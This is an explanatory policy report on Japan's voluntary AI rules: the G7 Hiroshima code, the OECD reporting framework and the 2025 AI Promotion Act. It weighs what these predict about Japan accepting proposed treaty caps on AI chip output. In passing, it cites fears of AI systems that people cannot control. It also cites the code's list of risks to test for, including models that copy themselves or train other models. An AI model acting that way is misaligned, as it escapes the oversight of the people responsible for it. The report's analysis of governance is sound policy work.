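# Japan's voluntary approach to AI rules and what it predicts about binding limits on AI chips

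## What a limit on AI chip output would ask of Japan

Japan governs artificial intelligence mainly through voluntary rules. In 2023, while it chaired the G7, its government led the drafting of a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The AI Safety Institute it opened in 2024 cannot compel companies to do anything, and the AI law that parliament passed in 2025 carries no penalties. No government has adopted a binding limit on how many AI chips the world's factories may make, though a few researchers have drafted versions. Such a limit would strongly affect Japanese industry, because Japanese companies supply many of the materials and machines that chip factories depend on. It is unclear whether the Japanese government would accept one, and its preference for voluntary AI rules is only part of the evidence.

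### AI chips and the case for limiting them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of that work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip does many of these multiplications at once. Manufacturers usually package the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which they stack in layers and place close to the processor so that data arrives fast enough to keep it busy. Data centres link thousands of these packages together.

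AI developers have improved their models largely by using more AI chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, write that the computing power behind the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years. They fear that further growth will produce systems that people cannot control, and they propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop very large training runs. One of these controls, a ceiling on chip output, would leave less hardware for unmonitored training and give regulators time to put safety checks in place. They target hardware because inspectors can measure it, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

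Chips also come from very few places. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), AI chip production depends on fewer than 20 factories, which makes output comparatively easy to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A cap would also have an immediate effect. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing power, and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

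A cap would probably not achieve much by itself. It would not cover existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, count 20.2 million of these at the frontier, some with no known owner. A fixed limit would also weaken as software improves, because the same chips could do more each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The two groups that propose a cap therefore combine it with other controls, including limits on training. Scher and colleagues would also limit research.

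### How a cap would work

Even people who want international control of AI rarely propose production caps. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found a cap in two, one of which Koopmanschap had co-written.

The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues is the more explicit. Governments would first agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip, using measures such as computing density, memory bandwidth or scores on a standard benchmark. Manufacturers of such chips would register their factories with an international body and report how many they make and where the chips go. Producing countries or blocs would then divide quotas among their own manufacturers under an international agreement. The proposal lists Japan as one of these producers, along with the United States, the European Union, Taiwan and South Korea. The quotas are modelled on the annual production limits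 for controlled drugs in the United States and on OPEC's oil quotas. A company would need a licence to produce above a set level. If it exceeded its quota or falsified its figures, it could be fined, lose its licence or be cut off from essential supplies.

To let inspectors verify their output, chipmakers would record every batch of wafers (the silicon discs on which they print chips) in a tamper-proof log, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping records. A separate register would track the inputs, so that nobody could equip a secret factory. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 catalogue of such measures, also lists satellite images and electricity readings as ways to confirm that a factory has shut down, if governments want it to stop altogether.

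Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, treat the cap as a reserve power. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers could build it safely. Under Article VI, an international technical body would monitor factories and "key inputs to chip production" and follow every new AI chip from fabrication, through testing and packaging, to a declared data centre. Any factory the body could not track would have to stop making AI chips until tracking was possible. In addition, an Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limit, for which nobody has proposed a number, would leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. It is meant to stop a country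 from building up enough capacity to race to superintelligence soon after leaving the agreement.

A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has nearly the same article on monitoring, halts and transfers but no annual limit. The notes to that article on the book's website present a total ban on new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring or preventing smuggling proved impossible, though a ban would also mean losing everything useful the chips could have done.

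All of this remains on paper. Scher and colleagues themselves write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### What a supplier country would have to accept

The clause on chipmaking equipment is probably the most demanding part of the November 2025 draft for Japan. The cap on chip output would fall mainly on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The draft defines chipmaking equipment as whatever manufacturers use to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, including lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, test and advanced packaging tools. Any sale of this equipment, between member countries or within one, would require the consensus of the Executive Council. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so both would have to agree before a Japanese company could sell a test machine to a customer in South Korea, or to a factory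 in Japan such as that of Rapidus, the state-backed company trying to make leading-edge chips.

AI chips would move more freely than chipmaking equipment, and sales of chips between members would be presumed allowed. Scher and colleagues give lifespan as the reason for the difference, since a chip is useful for a few years while a chipmaking machine can add to output for many. Sales of chips or equipment to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial.

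Japan's obligations would depend largely on an annex that has not been written yet. Members could freely trade equipment for making ordinary advanced chips, but the same cleaning machine can be used to make phone processors or AI chips, and the draft does not settle how to treat such machines. The treatment of materials is just as uncertain. Scher and colleagues name EUV lithography machines as an example of a key input and do not mention wafers or photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits. Al Ramiah and colleagues include "specialty photoresists" in their register of controlled inputs, along with mask blanks and inspection machines. Under their scheme, a Japanese chemical company would have to declare its sales, keep tamper-resistant transfer records and admit inspectors to its plants.

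Several other duties would fall on Japan as a member:

- Research that advances the fabrication of AI-relevant chips would count as restricted. The technical body would decide whether Japan had to monitor a given line of work or ban it. For toolmakers, whose business is to improve fabrication every year, this could matter more than the cap.
- If the Council approved a surprise inspection, Japan would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, to inspectors whom it had helped to approve.
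- Japan could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to send its large AI chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, into custody that the Council approved, or render them permanently inoperable.

Japan would have little formal say over any of this. The Council could admit new members and invite others to its discussions, but ordinary members could only send it recommendations, and the Council could amend the agreement by its own consensus. In the book's draft treaty, the Council has 15 seats, ten of them elected, and takes most decisions by majority. Japan could win a seat but would have no veto.

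### Japan's place in the supply chain

A chip factory coats a wafer with photoresist, shines a pattern onto it through a glass plate called a photomask, develops the image, etches the exposed areas and cleans the surface. It repeats this cycle many times (Mizuho Bank's industry researchers make this point about the printing step). Later the factory or a contractor tests the chips, cuts them from the wafer and packages them. Japanese companies are strong in several of these steps, even though few finished AI chips come from Japan. *Analysis of the Development and Future Strategies of Japan's Semiconductor Equipment* (2024), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, identifies coating, cleaning, wafer dicing and testing as Japan's strengths in chipmaking equipment.

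Market shares are harder to establish. The trade publication SemiMedia reports a forecast by Japan's equipment industry association that puts the country's share of the world chip equipment market at 30% by revenue, second to the United States. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*, a Korean news report that draws on the research firm QYResearch, puts three Japanese companies' combined share of the market for EUV photoresist at about 90%. The figures for wafers and individual machines come from a much weaker source, jpstock-reports' *Japan AI/Semiconductor Supply Chain*, an unsigned investor report. Its figure for EUV photoresist, 95%, is close to Digital Today's, which is somewhat reassuring, but its other figures are best treated as rough estimates.

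| Input | Japan's estimated share | Main companies | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chipmaking equipment, by revenue | 30% | Various | SemiMedia |
| EUV photoresist | About 90% | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical | Digital Today |
| Machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist and develop it | About 100% | Tokyo Electron | jpstock-reports |
| 300 mm silicon wafers | About 51% | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | jpstock-reports |
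| Test equipment | About 58% | Advantest | jpstock-reports |
| Dicing and grinding machines | About 75% | Disco | jpstock-reports |
| Insulating film for chip packages | Over 95% | Ajinomoto | jpstock-reports |

Memory is the exception, since none of the three HBM producers is Japanese. But Micron, an American company, makes memory chips at a large factory in Hiroshima, which any system monitoring memory production in Japan would cover. Kioxia, Japan's own large memory maker, produces flash memory, which stores data and is not used in HBM.

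Governments could cap AI chip output without Japan, up to a point. Inspectors with access to TSMC's factories and the three memory companies could count nearly all of the world's AI chips without Japan's consent. That consent matters more for keeping the count complete, because a country building an undeclared factory would need photoresist, wafers and machines, and would look to Japan for many of them. Japanese companies would be free to supply that factory unless Japan joined the agreement, which would close one of the main supply routes. Japan's suppliers also give it bargaining power, since a halt in their deliveries would disrupt the factories that the agreement was meant to keep running under supervision. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain at which a single region holds over 65% of the world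 market, and a cap would also need most of the other governments concerned to cooperate.

### Whether a rule binds, what it limits and who else accepts it

Arguments about what Japan would do tend to run together three features of a rule that can vary independently.

A rule is binding if it creates a legal duty. A voluntary code does not, even if every company follows it. A statute can be binding without carrying a penalty, and a treaty can bind a state that has not yet worked out how to make its companies comply.

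Another question is whether the rule limits quantity or destination. An export control limits destination by requiring a company to get a government licence before it sends listed goods abroad. Japan has placed controls of this kind on chipmaking equipment since 2023. A toolmaker that cannot get a licence for one customer may sell the same machine to another, and world output of chips can go on rising. A production cap restricts total output whoever the buyers are, so there may be no other customer to turn to. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish the two because production controls act on the companies that make chips, while export controls act on those who buy them across borders. The two can overlap, since a licensing office may ration how many chips a particular buyer gets, and Article VI of the November 2025 draft combines both types. Still, a government's acceptance of export controls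 does not show that it would accept a production cap.

The effect on Japanese machine makers also depends on who else is bound. A quota could apply to Japan alone, to Japan and its allies, or to every producer, including China. Japanese machine makers compete mostly with American and Dutch companies, and Chinese companies are catching up. The Japanese companies would lose orders to any competitor the limit didn't cover.

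### The prediction from style and its rivals

Someone who knew only Japan's AI policy might conclude that because the government prefers voluntary rules for AI, it will refuse binding limits on AI hardware.

The best argument that Japan's approach to AI rules predicts its response to a chip cap is that habits, ministries and business ties carry over from one issue to the next. The economy ministry, METI, helps to write Japan's guidance for AI companies and also directs industrial policy and export licensing for chips, so it would be central to any decision on a cap. Much of its influence has traditionally come through administrative guidance, meaning requests that have no legal force but that companies usually follow. This takes few inspectors and little litigation, whereas a quota would need staff to count wafers and lawyers to defend the count. The companies that METI consults on AI rules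 overlap with those that make chips and chipmaking equipment, and they would raise the same objections. Japan's AI diplomacy also supports the prediction, because Tokyo has argued for interoperability, meaning that countries' rules should fit together without being identical. National quotas leave less room for such differences, since they have to add up to one agreed total.

Three other explanations of Japan's conduct lead to different forecasts. The most familiar is the alliance with the United States. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) reports that Washington persuaded Japan to restrict exports of key chipmaking equipment in 2023, although some policymakers and industry leaders in Tokyo feared retaliation from Beijing. Japan also joined the US-led Pax Silica declaration on chip supply chains in December 2025. The Elcano Royal Institute stresses that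 the declaration is non-binding, so joining it is better evidence of alignment than of willingness to accept obligations. If the alliance explains Japan's conduct, Japan's response to a cap on AI chip output will largely follow the American one.

Commercial interest gives a less uniform forecast. Park notes that Japanese suppliers rely heavily on Chinese customers, and selling to them is already getting harder. TrendForce (2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers are taking share from Japanese, European and American rivals, and that chipmakers in China must now buy more than half of their equipment domestically when they add capacity. A cap would not hurt every Japanese company equally. Machine makers earn most when factories expand, so a freeze on output would hit them hard. Photoresist and wafer makers sell in proportion to the number of chips produced, so a cap that held output steady would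 keep their sales steady. A company that already had a quota might even gain from scarcity, as oil producers sometimes do. If commercial interest guides the Japanese government, its answer would depend on the level of the cap, on compensation and on which companies influenced it most.

The remaining explanation is that Japan accepts limits when its competitors face them too. American officials seem to have taken this concern seriously. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, the United States imposed its own controls first partly to prove that it would not ask allies for sacrifices it refused to make. An older example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits. Japan signed the treaty, which capped the tonnage of capital ships and allowed Japan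 three tons for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

For many possible caps, these explanations lead to the same answer. They lead to different answers if Washington supports a cap that leaves American toolmakers free to expand. Japan would sign if it put the alliance first and refuse if it put equal treatment first. If it put commercial interest first, its answer would depend on what Japanese companies received in return. A general preference for voluntary rules would also lead Japan to refuse. That preference would lead it to refuse even a cap that the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea and China had all accepted on the same terms, which the other explanations might not.

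## The G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct

Most of the evidence that Japan prefers voluntary rules for AI comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) that led to the G7's 2023 code of conduct. Japanese officials have promoted the code abroad since then. If Japan's preference for voluntary rules means it would refuse a binding limit on AI chips, the reasons it gave for choosing a voluntary code should also be reasons for refusing that limit.

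### How the G7 agreed the code

Japan had tried something similar when it chaired the G7 in 2016. Its communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister, proposed eight non-binding principles for AI research, including transparency, safety and controllability. According to Yoshinaga (2025), *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, they still helped shape the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies.

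The second attempt moved much faster, because ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025), a slide presentation by two officials of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), traces the sequence. The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki at the end of April 2023 and stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks". Three weeks later, at the Hiroshima summit, the leaders told ministers to set up a process for discussing generative AI by the end of the year, with help from the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The topics included governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation.

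One of the two officials, Yoichi Iida, chaired the working group that negotiated the texts, according to his speaker biography for the Asia Tech x Singapore technology conference. The leaders welcomed the guiding principles and the code on 30 October 2023, just over five months after the summit. On 1 December the ministers completed the package, which also included an OECD report on the risks and benefits of generative AI and a plan for joint projects.

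The code expands each of the eleven principles for developers of advanced AI into a set of recommended actions. In December the ministers extended the principles to everyone who works with AI and added a twelfth, on responsible use and digital literacy, which the code does not include.

### What a developer should do under the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations building the most advanced systems. It sets no threshold of computing power or capability, so each company decides for itself whether it is covered.

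The first action is the most demanding. Developers should look for risks and reduce them throughout a system's life, using their own testers and independent ones. The methods include red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Tests should take place at several points, especially before release, and developers should document them. The G7 lists the dangers to look for:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
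- offensive hacking
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- discrimination, disinformation and breaches of privacy
- a chain reaction that could affect an entire city

Under the code, developers should also watch for misuse after release (action 2), publish a report on every significant new release with test results and known limitations (action 3), and share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other companies, governments and researchers (action 4). They should write and disclose a risk management policy (action 5) and guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, against outside thieves and their own staff (action 6).

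The remaining actions are looser. Developers should label or watermark AI-generated content "where technically feasible" (action 7), give priority to safety research (action 8) and to work on problems such as climate change and health (action 9), help write international technical standards (action 10), and protect personal data and intellectual property (action 11).

In a passage outside the numbered list, the G7 comes close to prohibiting systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It calls them "not acceptable" and says organisations should not develop or deploy them, but the developer judges which risks are substantial. The code does not limit how large a model may be, how much computing power a company may use or how many chips it may buy.

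Companies need not endorse or follow the code, and the G7 created no regulator, complaints procedure or penalty to enforce it. Ordinary law still applies, and the code may gain some force through it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, point out that private contracts can refer to such a code, that it can influence decisions in liability cases, and that governments can write its contents into law.

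Companies in Japan have further reasons to pay attention. Yoshinaga writes that firms follow this kind of administrative guidance because they fear damage to their reputation, loss of official support or stricter regulation later. She cites the many technology companies that already followed the government's earlier AI guidelines, though she does not measure how well they did so. Most leading developers are American and have less to fear from the Japanese government's disapproval.

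The G7 also described the code as a step towards other rules, calling on organisations to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Japan led the drafting of this text, which implies that regulation will follow, at least in some countries.

### The OECD reporting framework

In the code, the G7 promised tools for monitoring how organisations apply it. Italy, which chaired the group in 2024, continued this work, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries tested it that summer. The monitoring was meant to cover only organisations that had chosen to apply the code. The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

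The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study published by the Brookings Institution, describe it ("HAIP" is short for the Hiroshima AI Process). The sections cover:

1. how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks
2. how it manages them and keeps its systems secure
3. what it publishes about its systems
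4. its internal governance and handling of incidents
5. labelling of AI-generated content
6. safety research
7. work for wider human benefit

Some questions called for a yes or no, while others left the organisation to describe its practice at whatever length it liked.

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. The first 19 reports, which appeared by 23 April 2025, included ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, seven Japanese companies and a South Korean preparatory school. Six more followed that year, including one from Amazon.

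Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". They confirm only that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate. In return, the OECD lists it under a Hiroshima Process brand, which is neither an endorsement nor a certificate that the organisation complies with the code. The OECD can remove an organisation that fails to report for over a year, gives false information or acts against what it reported. But without checks, it would probably learn of a false report only from a journalist, a whistleblower or a rival.

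The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also includes questions on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. According to an OECD press release (2026), the change extends the framework beyond large model developers, particularly to small and medium-sized companies. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* reports that several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice.

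By 19 November 2026 the OECD's public list showed 35 reports under the new version.

| Country of the organisation | Version 1 (2025) | Version 2.0 (to 19 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

All of the net growth comes from France and Canada. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so the ten new French organisations, most of them far from the frontier of AI development, probably reflect the host's recruiting more than a wider shift in companies' attitudes. Participation among the leading developers has held steady but not grown. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed again, while Meta and Chinese companies filed in neither round. Nine of the 25 organisations that filed under the first version had not yet filed under the second, although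 five of them, including Amazon and SoftBank, had pledged at the launch to do so.

### The Friends Group

Japan also recruited governments through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced at an OECD ministerial meeting in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions as members. Nordot (2024), a Japanese news service, reports that he pledged that day to take the lead in formulating global regulations on generative AI through the group.

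Membership commits a country to very little. Teramura and Iida write that members "are expected to support the spirit" of the principles and the code, and that the group meets to share information. Members do not have to pass laws, report to anyone or make their companies report. A parallel Partners' Community, open to companies and international organisations, encourages developers to take part in the OECD framework.

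Joining requires little of members, which helps to explain how quickly the group grew. It had 66 members by March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Of these, 34 attended that meeting in Tokyo, nine at ministerial level. They announced Action Plan 2026, a set of voluntary activities for members and partners over the following year. The ministry's Japanese summary of the plan, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, lists workshops on the reporting framework, seminars, and joint studies of how the framework fits with national systems.

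In May 2025, the list of members included the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea, which would all matter to a cap on AI chips, but not Taiwan or China.

### Why Japan chose this form

Japan's economy ministry, METI, had settled on non-binding guidance by 2021, two years before the Hiroshima summit. Its white paper that year argued that law could not keep up with the speed and complexity of AI, Habuka recalls in the CSIS interview *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*. Yoshinaga adds two other official reasons. The government sees AI as a remedy for the labour shortages of an ageing country, and it fears that detailed rules would stifle innovation. She also notes that METI recommended relying mainly on soft law (rules without legal force) "at least for the time being".

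Differences between legal systems gave Japan a further reason to prefer a voluntary code. By the time of the summit, the EU was well on its way to a binding AI Act. On the eve of the code's adoption, Reuters contrasted the EU, at the forefront of regulation, with the more hands-off approach of Japan and the United States. To accommodate these differences, the code allows jurisdictions to implement its actions in their own ways. Yoshinaga considers binding global rules unlikely because countries differ so much in legal traditions, institutional capacity and technology. She describes Japan's alternative as "incremental convergence", in which countries gradually align through shared principles and learn from one another. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) similarly states that, among regional approaches to AI transparency, "none is inherently superior".

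The wish to keep the United States involved probably mattered too, though this is an inference from the circumstances. Habuka and Socol de la Osa observe that most companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries, and the most important of these are American, so a code without the United States would have missed them. An agreement that created legal duties would have had to get through an American system in which, they report, more than 105 AI bills were pending in August 2024, whereas a voluntary code needed only the administration's agreement.

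Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that interoperable rules across the G7 would save companies from paying twice to comply and would help innovation spread. They think the code could help by giving companies common guidance whatever their national law, and by giving governments a shared basis for their own laws, which would bring those laws closer together.

*Bridging frameworks*, an OECD paper by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports that the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions touched on matters covered by EU requirements and that 58% of those aligned strongly or partly, which is a little under half of the questionnaire. The overlap mostly helps companies that have already prepared evidence for the EU, since they can reuse it in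 a Hiroshima report. The OECD warns that taking part in the Hiroshima process does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

### Criticism, and whether companies changed their practice

Bogen and colleagues, who give the most thorough assessment, read the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, surveyed the AI community (110 people replied) and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model, so readers could seldom compare the reports directly. Most answers were general. Organisations described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny mainly pointed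 to documents they had already published.

Reporting is also voluntary, and fewer than half of the 17 organisations that advised on the framework's design filed a report. The companies that most need watching may be the ones that don't report, and the framework cannot require them to.

Civil society groups object to the code being voluntary. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group in the Partners' Community, describes its position in *Hiroshima AI Process*. It welcomed the process as progress but told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It urged the governments to turn the principles into enforceable law.

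Supporters answer that companies take part because the framework is loose. In its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), Business at OECD, which represents business at the OECD, says it values a common format that each organisation can use at its own discretion. Bogen and colleagues partly agree. They say a flexible questionnaire could accommodate both a telecoms operator and a model developer, and warn that demanding too much detail could drive smaller companies away. They still recommend clearer guidance, some quantitative measures, and a statement in each report of which parts an independent auditor has reviewed. They also mention University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 participating organisations and met objections to scoring the reports, which could show companies in a bad light.

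Version 2.0 addresses some of the criticism about comparability but none of the criticism about checking. It also leaves gaps in content. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, finds that a company could still describe its risk management process without naming any of the risks it faces or saying how it reduces them.

There is little evidence that the code has changed how companies behave. According to Bogen and colleagues, the reporting process can help an organisation to clarify responsibilities, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. The OECD (2025) found that many of the first reporters were developing more sophisticated ways of testing their systems. Both findings rely on what companies report about themselves, and neither study compares a company's conduct before and after it took part. The companies might have made the same improvements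 anyway, since they faced similar pressure from customers, investors and the EU's AI Act. In the second round, 20 of the 26 reporting organisations that build or deploy AI agents described specific ways of identifying the risks, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, but this is only a rough picture of practice at one point in time. Sixteen organisations have now reported under both versions, so researchers could begin to look for changes, although the new questions will make comparison harder.

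### How far the case bears on chips

The argument that Japan's habits will carry over from AI rules to chips relies partly on the same ministries and companies being involved. The Hiroshima Process only modestly supports this. Iida and Teramura work for MIC, which also runs the Friends Group, whereas METI would be mainly responsible for a cap on AI chips. The Japanese companies that report to the OECD are mostly telecoms operators, IT firms and online businesses. Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Shin-Etsu and the other equipment and materials makers that a cap would affect most are not among them.

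The Hiroshima Process also had lower stakes than a binding limit on AI chips would. No government took on a legal duty and no company had to make or sell less of anything, so Japan gave up very little by leading it. Supporting the code did not imply opposition to binding rules, since France, Germany and Italy endorsed it and are also bound by the EU's AI Act. The case does show a preference about method. When Japan held the chair and could choose the agenda, it looked for compatible rules and left each country to decide on enforcement. A production quota would take that choice away, so Japanese negotiators might well begin by asking for something looser. The Hiroshima Process does not show how they would respond if the other producers insisted.

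## The AI Promotion Act and the AI Safety Institute

Japan had to accommodate countries with very different legal systems in the Hiroshima Process. It had no such constraint at home, but the AI law it passed in May 2025 still had no penalties. The government now wants to add them. In November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of the most advanced AI to take safety measures and report serious incidents, and would penalize companies that defy official orders. Japan's preference for voluntary rules looks less fixed than its record up to 2025 suggests, although the bill would not limit how much AI anyone builds.

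### How Japan settled on a promotion law

In early 2024 Japan seemed to be heading for a stricter law. The government signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*, and some of the pressure came from within the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). That February, four lawyers and a law professor from a working group of the party's AI project team drafted a proposal on legal rules for the most capable, or "frontier", AI models, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards such rules. They also asked whether Japan needed a law to make the Hiroshima Process guidelines effective, since the Process had left each government to decide how to do that.

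The LDP project team as a whole wanted fewer binding rules. Its white paper that April, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), took companies' voluntary action as the foundation and proposed adding guidelines and only the minimum necessary "hard law", or legally binding rules. The paper's subtitle set the goal of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. In May, officials kept both voluntary action and hard law open as options. The AI Strategy Team's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024) devoted one section to when hard law should apply and another to developers of high-impact, high-risk AI.

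The Cabinet Office then handed the question to a study group, which met seven times between July 2024 and February 2025. According to the minutes of the last meeting, the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the group, and the director of the AI Safety Institute was his deputy. Other members came from Fujitsu, the business federation Keidanren, a software industry association and an association of consumer advisers. Two of the five people who wrote the February 2024 draft of legal rules for frontier AI, Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai, were also members. A third, Atsushi Okada, sat on the AI Strategy Council, which met jointly with the group. The group recommended something milder than the 2024 draft.

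The public had four weeks to comment on the group's draft report. The AI Strategy Council and study group's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) reports 4,557 comments, 4,217 from individuals and 340 from 38 organisations, including associations of newspapers, record companies and electronics manufacturers. According to the council and study group's summary of the final version, the group recommended that the government combine existing laws with guidelines, investigate problems, advise companies and keep studying further rules for future risks.

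Japan's Cabinet Office justified the bill by saying that Japan was lagging behind in developing and using AI, and that many citizens were concerned about AI. The government gave more weight to the lag. According to *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Japan ranked 12th in the world for private investment in AI, and the government designed the Act to encourage investment by avoiding strict rules and penalties. The case for a stricter law had also lost one of its foreign examples in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the American executive order on AI that Tonomura and colleagues had cited.

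The cabinet submitted the bill on 28 February 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*), and the upper house passed it on 28 May (Asia News Network, *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill*, 2025).

### What the Act requires

The Act has 28 articles, and the government has published an English translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025). Article 2 defines AI-related technology as the technology needed to reproduce human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, and the information systems that use it. The Act sets no threshold for size, capability or computing power, so it covers both a company that makes a chatbot and a shop that uses one.

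Most of the duties fall on the state. The national government must draw up AI policy and use AI in its own offices (Article 4), widen access to large-scale computing facilities and data (Article 12), train specialists (Article 14) and take part in writing international norms (Article 17). Research institutes should try to develop AI, citizens should try to learn about it, and both should try to cooperate with the government.

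Only Article 7 places much responsibility on companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a legal newsletter. Companies should endeavour to use AI to become more efficient, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. Lawyers disagree about how binding this is. FPF reads it as a non-binding duty to make reasonable efforts, which is common in Japanese law. *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, by the law firm White & Case, describes duties that simply lack a penalty. The official translation supports White & Case's reading, because Article 7 attaches "endeavor" to the use of AI and "must" to cooperation. Officials also wrote that businesses must cooperate in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a briefing for its advisers. On that reading Article 7 is already binding, but the duty is so general that a company could hardly tell when it had broken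 it.

The Act also sets up an AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, with every other cabinet minister as a member. It coordinates the ministries' work on AI and drafts the AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopts. It can ask ministries and local governments for documents and explanations and, where "particularly necessary", can ask anyone else for cooperation (Article 25). Hiroki Habuka, quoted by the software company ManageEngine, sees the Act mainly as a way for the Cabinet Office to act as a "control tower" when AI risks change.

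The government's powers over companies come from two other articles. Article 13 requires it to issue guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and use the results to give guidance, advice and information or "take other necessary measures". The Act does not list those measures, and it includes no power to issue orders and no penalties. Its supplementary provisions require the government to review the Act as international trends and social conditions change. This clause became important in 2026.

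### What happens when a developer refuses

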